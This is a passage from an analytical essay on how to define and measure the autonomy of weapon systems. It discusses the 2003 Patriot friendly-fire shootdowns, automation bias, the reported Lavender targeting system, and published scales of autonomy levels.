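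Lundgren and Wood raise five main objections to this definition. One is that the word "agent" covers too much, because it would include human clones, and also too little, because agency implies moral responsibility. This objection is weak as a criticism of what Taddeo and Blanchard mean, because they use "agent" in its technical sense, which covers quite simple programs, and say they want to avoid treating machines as human. It is more reasonable as advice about wording for lawyers, who use the term differently.

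They also complain about faulty weapons, since a broken weapon is no longer "able to" select targets. This matters more for law than for self-direction, because a broken weapon can still have permission to attack.

Lundgren and Wood also think that "kinetic force" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. They are right that a jammer could choose among targets much as a Harpy does. But they criticise the usual, broader definition for covering a chatbot that posts propaganda, so any term wider than "kinetic" would need some limit on what counts as an attack, or it might cover the chatbot too.

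Their objection to defining a weapon by the purpose of its deployment is stronger. Under such a definition, an autonomous drone armed with missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight and become one again if someone switched it to strike mode halfway through. A driverless car would be an autonomous weapon while an insurgent used it to ram a gate. These results are awkward for a law that has to specify which objects it covers. But we would expect self-direction to change in this way, because the drone has no freedom to use force while its orders are only to look, and it gains some when the orders change.

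The most serious charge is that the definition isn't neutral. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that rewrites its own program couldn't pass the required tests, so defining autonomous weapons by this ability would make all of them illegal before anyone had discussed the matter.

This criticism mostly fails against the definition as written. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon "may" be able to change its rules but doesn't have to be, and Taddeo and Blanchard explicitly accept that a rule-based system can qualify. Lundgren and Wood extend the criticism to changes of internal state, but homing missiles constantly change state without learning. Lundgren and Wood have some excuse for their reading, because shortly after accepting rule-based systems, Taddeo and Blanchard describe their definition as if it required an ability to change rules. Taddeo and Blanchard also give the weights of a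 neural network as an example of an internal state, and a network learns by changing those weights. The criticism does hold against this stricter version of the definition.

A weapon can have self-direction without learning, but learning still matters because it can change what the weapon attacks. For example, a munition authorised to attack one type of radar might learn during use that a certain type of lorry is usually parked nearby, and start attacking those lorries as well. It would then have widened a target description that people thought they had fixed, without anyone authorising the change.

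### Whether a programmed machine can direct itself

Some people make the opposite complaint, that even a very sophisticated weapon has no self-direction because it only does what people programmed it to do. In a 2018 statement that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, Israel said that autonomous weapons should not be regarded as "deciding" anything, because humans are always the ones who decide. The argument can be set out as follows:

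1. People write all the rules that a machine follows.
2. If people write all the rules, they settle everything that the machine does.
3. A machine directs itself only if it settles something itself.
4. Therefore, no programmed machine directs itself.

The first premise is true of a simple program but doubtful for a trained network, whose rules come from training. Still, the network wouldn't exist without people's choices, so we can accept the premise for the sake of argument.

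The second premise is false. Suppose a woman leaves her house to "my eldest grandchild living at my death". She has written the entire rule and it leaves nothing to chance, but she hasn't settled who will get the house, because that depends on facts she doesn't know. A crew that launches a Harpy is in the same position. The rule and the radar signals together determine which radar the Harpy hits, and the crew supplied only the rule. If they knew where every radar was, when each would transmit and exactly how the Harpy would fly, they could pick the target by choosing when to launch, leaving nothing for the weapon to settle even though its program was the same.

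The third premise is true, but "settles something itself" can mean either choosing ends, such as whether to fight or what is worth destroying, or settling particulars, such as which of 40 radars to attack. Operational autonomy requires only settling particulars, which a Harpy does without having any ends of its own. Lundgren and Wood have something like the choice of ends in mind when they say that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a philosophical, ethical or legal sense. If self-direction meant choosing ends, the conclusion would be right about the Harpy and probably about every weapon now in service.

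A defender of the argument could reply that the crew settled the matter by accepting in advance that the Harpy might hit any of the 40 radars. That acceptance does make the crew answerable for whichever radar is hit, since, as Bradshaw and colleagues say, only people are held responsible for the consequences. But accepting all 40 is different from choosing one. If the crew had chosen radars one by one, they might have spared one that stood beside a clinic. They chose only the type and the area, so they never had to consider the clinic.

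## When ability and freedom do not match

People can give a machine more or less freedom than its ability justifies. Bradshaw and colleagues show this in a diagram with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-direction on the vertical, and name a typical problem for each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| High self-direction | Over-trust: people let the machine act in situations it can't handle | Not well understood: the machine can do the work, but people can't follow or predict what it does |
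| Low self-direction | Burden: people have to do most of the work themselves | Under-reliance: people stop the machine from doing things it could do well |

Designers want to leave the "burden" corner by raising ability and freedom together. Even if they succeed, the result may be what co-author David Woods calls "strong silent automation", a capable machine that doesn't show people what it is doing or why. Suppose an operator sees a drone leave its planned route. It may have found a better one, or an enemy may be feeding it false satellite signals. The operator should let it continue in the first case and take over in the second, but can't tell which is happening.

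The diagram is only a sketch, since neither axis has a unit. The ability a system needs to justify a given amount of freedom also depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in ten can't safely work alone, even though a robot vacuum cleaner that misses one patch of floor in ten can.

### The Mars rovers

Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate under-reliance with NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A failure would have been very expensive, and NASA didn't fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail.

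It is less clear that NASA was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rover driving itself has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of getting stuck for good, and that careful planning by engineers cuts this to 1 in 5,000. Over 500 days, the chance of losing the rover is about 39 percent if it drives itself and about 10 percent if the engineers plan every move. NASA might sensibly keep control even though the rover is so reliable on any given day, but it might also sensibly let the rover drive itself if that tripled the ground it could explore. Calling the restrictions under-reliance assumes that the exploration they prevented was worth more than the reduction in risk.

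In war, holding a machine back can also cost lives, as may have happened with the Phalanx left on standby aboard the Stark.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. This is probably the best-documented case of over-trust in a weapon.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it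 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to control each step.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq and starting its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

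Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft partly by its flight path. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The inquiry also found faults in both the aircraft and the battery that help explain the missing answer. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. Here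 the word means that the battery was cut off from other people, which is almost the opposite of a machine working without its crew.

After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything was fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley, a battery reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected position, found no missile there, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

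The official findings don't fully fit this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation blamed two Patriot batteries for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile, and found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary didn't explain how. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the summary came out more than 20 months after the accident. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this recommendation relied on hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. It matters which account is right because better aircraft recognition would help if the software misread a real jet, but might not if it tracked something that wasn't there.

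There was less disagreement about the Tornado. American investigators concluded that the crew that shot it down had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### A system trusted too far

Patriot did very well at its main job in 2003. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight clear successes and one probable one. It was much worse at telling a missile from a friendly aircraft in a crowded sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged.

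Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the error rate was low, at one in 20,500. As in the invented drone survey, real targets were so rare that a few mistakes made up a large share of the attacks.

The Army had reason to know about the weakness. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but crew training never incorporated the results. The Army's culture instead emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also acknowledged that the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years,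 and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not the war it was in, and recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force reacted faster and more drastically. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such approval before a ballistic missile lands. Within two weeks, the military had gone from trusting Patriot too much to something close to relying on it too little, though the weapon's ability had not changed. The restriction mattered little in the end because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending.

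### Formal and effective self-direction

The British inquiry describes a crew that decided to shoot at the Tornado. Hawley suggests that batteries were already in automatic mode by then, in which case the system would have fired the missile unless the crew stopped it. These arrangements are very different in principle, but the Tornado would probably have been shot down under either, because the crew had one symbol on a screen, an unanswered query, a minute to think and years of training to trust the system.

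Formal self-direction is the freedom that rules and settings give a machine. Effective self-direction is the freedom it has in practice, which depends on what people can do about its choices. If an officer must approve every attack, the machine formally has no freedom to attack. But if the officer has no time to consider refusing, or no information that could justify it, the machine's choice stands. Hawley makes nearly the same point when he calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

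To refuse a machine's choice, a person needs a button to do it with, enough time, and information that the machine hasn't already taken into account. They also have to know what the controls do, which was the difficulty with the order to bring the launchers to "ready". And they need to feel free to refuse. A sailor who expects to be blamed for a hit on the ship but not for a wasted shot may not feel free to refuse.

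One can estimate a machine's effective self-direction by asking what would have happened if it had chosen the wrong target. If the person would probably have noticed and stopped it, they have real control, even if they approve nearly everything. If they would have approved the wrong target as readily as the right one, requiring their approval adds little control.

### Twenty seconds

The time available is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. Suppose a missile flies at a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship detects it 10 kilometres away and has to respond before it comes within 4 kilometres. The crew then have

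(10,000 − 4,000) / 300 = 20 seconds.

If five missiles arrive together and one operator has to approve each response, that leaves 20 / 5 = 4 seconds for each.

Now suppose that checking one track properly takes 8 seconds. The operator can check two tracks and then has 4 seconds left for the other three. If the weapon needs approval to fire, the operator will probably approve those three without looking, because otherwise three missiles will get through. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, the operator can check the same two tracks and the weapon will fire at the other three. Formally, the first weapon has no freedom to fire by itself and the second has a great deal, but in both cases a person has checked only two of the five tracks.

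Detecting the missiles at 16 kilometres would double the operator's time to 40 seconds, and a second operator would help about as much. The crew could also treat the five missiles as one group and make a single decision in 20 seconds, although this would be risky if one of the five might be an airliner.

More time helps a crew only if they can learn something in it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, three times as long as the crew in this example, but lacked much of the information they needed. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

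### Deference to machine advice

A person with enough time and information may still go along with whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call this unwarranted reliance automation bias. Studies summarised by Human Rights Watch (2024), including some on military uses, found that digital tools can make people check results less carefully, and that people may keep trusting a tool even when other information contradicts it. Hawley, who reviewed the research for the Army, thinks people are very poor at supervising a system that nearly always works. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Supervisors have little to do for long periods, lose track of the situation, and then have to catch up in seconds when something goes wrong.

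The Patriot accidents are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may seem, because there was no comparison group of crews who judged the same tracks without the computer's label. The Army had also told its crews to trust the system, so they may have been following their training rather than showing a natural tendency to defer. If so, different training ought to help. The Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events didn't go as expected. He also says the training hadn't become much longer, so this doesn't settle whether thorough training would work.

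Operators can also trust a system too little and, as Hawley describes, interfere when it needs to act quickly. The Air Force's decision to withdraw Patriot's authority shows that an organisation can go from deferring to a system to distrusting it after one or two bad weeks.

A careful person will approve most recommendations if most of them are right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the system. The following invented example compares three people who each review 100 recommended targets, of which 10 are wrong.

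| Reviewer | Wrong targets refused (of 10) | Right targets refused (of 90) | Approval rate | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 1 | 9 | 90% | 9 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, but the random one lets through more than four times as many mistakes. To tell them apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. An army could test its officers in exercises by planting some wrong targets and counting how many they catch. It could test the analysts who check Maven's labels in the same way. Without such a test, a government's report of how often its officers reject a machine's advice shows very little about how well they review it.

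### Lavender

The most disputed case of this kind concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to choose people to kill in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, told Democracy Now! that Lavender had helped produce a list of as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army approved the use of these lists without requiring officers to check thoroughly why the machine had picked someone. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male.

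If the reports are right, this was a sharp change. Fortune (2024) writes that Israel previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment identified the target as a senior Hamas operative.

The reported error rate was about 10 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples of possible errors, such as a man who shares a Hamas member's name or has inherited a member's phone number. Checking that the target is male would catch neither mistake. Even with plenty of time, an officer who checked only that would leave to the machine the important part of the choice, which is whether the man belongs to an armed group.

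The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions.

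Part of the disagreement could arise because the statement describes what directives require, while the sources describe what officers did. The directives could exist and officers could still have done the 20-second checks. But the two sides can't both be right about whether a system for predicting membership existed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

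The evidence for the reported practice is serious, but it comes from only six unnamed intelligence sources. The Conversation points out that the Guardian's report relied on the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them, but that the evidence suggests the army valued speed over accuracy.

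Human Rights Watch added evidence from the military itself in September 2024. It cited a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. That is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. However, Human Rights Watch couldn't document when or where the army used the tool, or how far officers combined it with other intelligence.

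The method described in the presentation starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. A program looks for features they share, then scores other residents by how closely they match. A book by the head of Unit 8200 suggests that those features might include being in a chat group with a suspect, or changing phones or addresses often. Many people in a war zone change phones and addresses for innocent reasons. Officers reportedly set the score above which the army could treat someone as a target, so they controlled the length of the list but not the reasons a particular person was on it.

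On these accounts, Lavender has no formal freedom to use force. Officers approve each strike, and a pilot or another soldier carries it out. +972 Magazine itself says that Israel isn't relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. However, the system had considerable effective freedom to determine who was attacked if the account of 20-second reviews is accurate, but little if the army's description of independent examinations is. A definition based only on whether a human approved the strike would not distinguish between these two cases.

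Not every officer seems to have regretted this. The London Review of Books quotes a soldier who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" because the machine "did it coldly". His trust might have been justified if human analysts under stress made errors even more often than the machine. But he would have needed to know both error rates, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would struggle to find out either.

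### Limits set beforehand

People may be able to keep control of a weapon without reviewing each attack if they set narrow limits beforehand and use the weapon only where those limits make sense. Hawley accepts that a highly automated defence is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, since people approving each shot would be overwhelmed.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that demands for "meaningful human control" assume a simple machine and a commander who micromanages it. They would rather treat the machine somewhat like a subordinate under mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the operation's purpose, constraints and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. The paper doesn't claim that every principle of mission command carries over to machines. One principle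 that matters here is trust, which in Australian doctrine depends on competence at the assigned task.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people are meaningfully involved only if they can understand, challenge and override what a system produces, so passive monitoring isn't enough. But they accept that people can exert this influence through the system's design as well as at the moment of decision. They also think that risk rises when people become less engaged, not simply when a machine becomes more autonomous.

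The argument for limits works well for Phalanx. It also works well for Safeguard, because there is little at the edge of space that Safeguard could have mistaken for a missile.

Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement also set limits beforehand. These limits failed over Kuwait because they were too broad and many friendly aircraft were flying there. This counts against the way the Army used the argument more than against the argument itself. Criteria based on Iraq's actual missiles might have saved the Tornado without giving the Patriot crew more time to decide, whereas a stricter approval requirement might have changed nothing.

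The F/A-18 is a harder case for every approach. Annett and Giordano recommend mandatory human checkpoints before a system crosses certain thresholds, and putting the launchers on standby was such a checkpoint. It failed because the officer who took them off standby either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire by themselves. Tighter criteria might not have helped either, if interference produced the missile on the screen. Whether people intend to control a weapon through approvals or through advance limits, they have to know what it will do when they change a setting. Patriot's operators were near two corners of the diagram, the one where people trust the machine too much and the one where they don't understand it well enough.

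The argument gives the least support to the reported use of Lavender. Membership of an armed group is a question of status, and its members live among a large civilian population, so the operating conditions aren't narrow. The limit on targets was a score, and no commander had written down the features that produced it.

No one had to decide within seconds to stop an incoming missile. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which twelve people working full time could finish in three months. Some of the intelligence would go out of date in that time, and ten minutes may still be too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group. But if officers did spend only 20 seconds on each person, they did so because the army wanted many targets quickly, and it could have used more reviewers or accepted a shorter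 list.

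## Why autonomy is a matter of degree

Patriot doesn't fit neatly under either "autonomous" or "not autonomous", because its freedom to fire depended on its mode and its ability depended on what was in the sky. Many writers conclude that autonomy is a matter of degree. Hepworth and colleagues describe this view as generally accepted, and Lundgren and Wood think it more useful to treat autonomy as a sliding scale than to keep arguing about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. Wide agreement doesn't make the claim true, but there is an argument for it:

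1. A system's self-sufficiency can be higher or lower at each stage of the loop.
2. Its self-direction can be wider or narrower in scope, area and duration.
3. Operational autonomy consists of self-sufficiency and self-direction.
4. Therefore, operational autonomy comes in degrees.

### Testing the argument

The claim that self-sufficiency is a matter of degree is the easiest to support. In Shaya's tests on radar images, accuracy fell further each time the gap between training and test angles widened, and the figures show no point at which the network stopped being able to recognise vehicles. A machine either meets a required standard or doesn't, but people choose that standard, and machines that meet it still differ in how self-sufficient they are.

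Self-direction also varies in degree. A commander could let a LOCAAS search all 62 square miles it can cover or only ten, for half an hour or five minutes, and for one type of launcher or three. Some permissions come in steps, such as whether a gun may fire without approval. But one step can still allow more self-direction than another, and a commander can grant the permission for some targets but not others, as when the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

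Operational autonomy is defined here as self-sufficiency and self-direction, and the definition should be judged by whether it suits its purpose. Lundgren and Wood's sliding scale runs from simple mechanical devices to full moral agents. But they also hold that machines only ever execute processes. If so, executing them better can't bring a machine closer to moral agency, and the scale combines two different things. Operational autonomy avoids this problem because it doesn't include moral agency.

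Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A citizen's right to vote depends on age, which increases continuously, yet nobody has 70 percent of a right to vote. The argument also needs the premise that raising any one component while the others stay the same makes a system more autonomous. That is reasonable for an engineering notion that describes how little a machine depends on people, but it would be false of a legal category with a cut-off.

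The extra premise also shows that the conclusion is modest, since it doesn't cover cases in which one component rises and another falls. The same problem arises when we compare the sizes of two wardrobes, because one may be taller and the other deeper, but there we can multiply height, width and depth to get a volume. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine the components of autonomy into a similar overall measure.

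### Ten levels of control

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe how work is divided between a person and a computer, and are given here as Marra and McNeil reproduce them.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
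| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts, and ignores the person |

For the decision to fire, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5 and its automatic mode roughly at level 6. That distinction is useful, but the levels aren't equal steps, and they don't all describe the same thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the weapon has fired. A weapon at level 9 therefore has no more freedom to fire than one at level 7.

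The scale also does not measure how well the computer performs. A program that picked targets at random and ignored its operator would be at level 10.

A single rating is especially hard to assign to a machine that does one stage of the loop alone and needs a person for the next. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan himself, therefore rated each of the four stages separately. Under their method, software that finds and labels vehicles but leaves every choice to an officer rates high for analysis and low for decision. According to Marra and McNeil, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's eleven-level scale, which covers groups of vehicles under one operator, also allows for differences between stages.

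Rating the stages separately describes a system better, but does not necessarily predict well how people will use it. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real life. This matters more when a designer wants to know whether a crew will notice a mistake than when the aim is to record which work the machine does.

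### Adding the mission and the surroundings

A thermostat and a combat robot might both run without help, but the robot has a much harder job. The American framework ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) therefore rates a machine on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes related guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which calls a system fully autonomous if it can accomplish its mission "within a defined scope" without human intervention. Full autonomy is therefore relative to the scope someone defines. A thermostat could be fully autonomous by this definition, so the mission and environment axes are needed to show that its job is much simpler than the robot's.

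The control theorist Panos Antsaklis proposed a formula along similar lines, which appears in the survey of earlier measures in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*:

*L* = *M*<sub>g</sub> × *M*<sub>u</sub>.

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> measures the goals a system can achieve by itself and *M*<sub>u</sub> measures the uncertainty it can cope with. If we counted goals and kinds of uncertainty, a machine with 12 goals and one kind of uncertainty would get the same score, 12, as a machine with three goals and four kinds. The first might be a factory robot that fails whenever the lighting changes, and the second might be a drone that can find, follow and photograph a lorry in rain, fog, dust or darkness. The formula gives them the same level, although nobody choosing between them would treat them as equivalent.

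Marra and McNeil also use three attributes. Independence is how rarely an operator has to interact with the machine, adaptability is how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings, and discretion is how far it can change its plan without guidance. They illustrate discretion with the robot that meets a boulder. Normally it considers only actions with at least a 90 percent chance of success, but its only way forward is a jump with an 80 percent chance. A robot with little discretion stops and calls for help, while one with more lowers its threshold and jumps.

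The example shows why more autonomy can mean more risk even if the machine's skill stays the same. The robot that jumps is no better at jumping. But Marra and McNeil define discretion as both the ability and the authority to change a plan, which mixes self-sufficiency with self-direction. A robot may stop at the boulder because it can't plan a jump, in which case better software would help, or because its programmers have forbidden one, in which case a new order would help.

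Paul Scharre's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (War on the Rocks) separates three other dimensions: the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision being automated. The command relationship has a fairly clear order, from a person in the loop, to a person on the loop, to a person out of the loop. Complexity has only a rough order, and people disagree about where the boundaries lie. Types of decision have no order, because choosing a target is much more dangerous than choosing a route but isn't a higher degree of autonomy.

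Scharre therefore calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term and suggests asking instead whether a machine has enough autonomy for the job. An aircraft that takes off, lands and flies between points alone may have enough for surveillance, even if people make every other decision. On this view, autonomy can increase but has no maximum.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Most of these scales require knowledge of how a machine works and what its users have told it to do. An army facing an unfamiliar enemy drone has neither. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* proposes a procedure for that situation:

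1. Make a table of the actions that a person would take, such as turning left.
2. Watch the machine and record each of its actions that appears in the table.
3. If the machine and the person used the same set of actions, calculate the edit distance between the two sequences.
4. Convert the distance into a level from 1 (0.0 to 1.9) to 5 (5.0 to 5.9).

An edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If a person gets round a boulder with "left, forward, right, forward" and a robot goes "left, forward, forward, right, forward", the two differ by one insertion, which puts the robot at level 1. If the robot took smaller steps and needed five more forward moves than the person, the distance would be 5 and it would be at level 5, although it would be slower and no more autonomous.

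A deeper problem is that acting differently from a person isn't the same as acting without one. A drone flown remotely by a clumsy pilot could score high, while a drone that had learned to imitate a good pilot perfectly would score zero. The paper treats the score only as a minimum level, which guards against underrating the imitator but not against overrating the clumsy pilot's drone. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial on real machines. The aim is sound, though, because a machine may be more or less autonomous in use than its designers specified.

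Robert Meakin's earlier measure, which the same paper lists, uses a more relevant kind of observation. It compares the number of changes in a machine's surroundings with the number of times that a supervisor interacts with it:

(changes − interactions) / changes.

With 50 changes and five interactions, the result is (50 − 5) / 50 = 0.9. But each interaction counts the same, whether the supervisor corrects the drone's height or tells it which house to bomb.

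Recent measures come mostly from other fields, where people now delegate long tasks to software agents. Two rates in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns chemistry, come close to the distinction between freedom and ability. One divides the number of points where a person must approve something by the number of consequential decisions:

*R*<sub>H</sub> = *N*<sub>gate</sub> / *N*<sub>decision</sub>.

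One measure of autonomy is the number of mandatory approvals per consequential decision, and another is the share of attempts in which the system completes a given loop. A targeting system with eight consequential decisions and two mandatory approvals would have a rate of 2 / 8 = 0.25 on the first measure. The rate would be the same whether the approvals covered the search area and the final shot or the take-off time and the choice of camera. An approval that an officer gives after four seconds also counts as much as one that takes an hour.

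*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, likewise scores a system's initiative and its control over decisions separately, each from 0 to 1. It then combines them into one Autonomy Score, which hides the difference between them. Its proposal to keep measuring while the system runs is more useful for weapons, since the degree of autonomy can change with time and task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* rates agents by inspecting their code. Inspecting a weapon's code could show whether it contains a step that waits for approval, but not what orders a commander has given or whether anyone reads the screen before approving.

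A measure of autonomy for medical equipment has nearly the same four parts as the targeting loop. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) explains that the measure gives a score between 0 and 1, depending on whether a person or a computer does each of four jobs: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. If the score were simply the share of jobs done by the computer, the 16 possible arrangements would produce only five different scores, and six of them would score 0.5. These six include a computer that monitors and generates options while a surgeon selects one and operates, and a computer that selects an option and operates while the surgeon does the other two jobs.

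The table compares the main proposals with the two parts of operational autonomy.

| Proposal | Self-sufficiency | Self-direction | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Barely covered | Levels 1 to 6 | What the person learns afterwards |
| Levels for each stage | Who does the work, but not how well | At the decision stage | – |
| ALFUS | Mission and environment | Part of human independence | – |
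| Marra and McNeil's attributes | Adaptability, part of the other two | Part of independence and discretion | – |
| Scharre's dimensions | – | Command relationship | Complexity and type of decision |
| Observed behaviour | – | – | Resemblance to a person |
| Approvals and completed loops | Completed loops | Approvals | – |

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found that the studies were of little help to designers. A single level describes a vehicle poorly over a whole mission because a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at the same time. A drone may hold its altitude by itself while a pilot aims the camera and an officer considers whether to fire. It is then at several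 levels at once, and the division of work may change a minute later.

The Board also thought that levels had done damage because the armed services used them as roadmaps, treating each level as a harder step towards a better machine. Developers then added functions to reach the next level without considering how operators and machine would work together. This led to brittle designs and extra staff to fill the gaps. The Board's view is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but it would explain why an "unmanned" aircraft can need so many people.

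Bradshaw and colleagues agree and add seven objections. In several about design, they complain that levels provide little information about teamwork, don't help to make a machine understandable, encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence, and give software engineers too little guidance. The two critiques aren't wholly independent, since the Board cites earlier work by David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors.

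For anyone comparing weapons, their most important objection is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal". It isn't always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale, and a machine may be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-direction in the same situation. The landmine presents the same problem because it has an extreme score for lack of control but a low one for intelligence, and dividing the scale more finely wouldn't help.

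Autonomy can still be a matter of degree. The Defense Science Board itself calls it a continuum, from human control of every decision to a machine that controls many functions under high-level supervision. The Board proposes replacing levels with a framework that has three views of a system: which functions people and computers perform at each rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and what the designers trade away for each gain. For example, a planner that produces the best route in expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

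Defenders of levels can reply that levels still help people communicate. The Board comes close to conceding this when it says that Sheridan's levels were meant as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, and that it was a mistake to read them as milestones. Such a vocabulary can be valuable. The officer who brought the Patriot launchers to "ready" needed to know that they would then fire unless someone stopped them. If he had learned the scale, he could have understood this from the label "Level 6 for ballistic missiles".

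Levels of autonomy are also hard to avoid in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) lists six levels for cars and six for spacecraft, and describes a NASA tool for finding the level that best balances cost, safety and efficiency. A single number may be enough to tell a customer whether a car can drive itself on a motorway, because carmakers share a scale and the task is fairly uniform.

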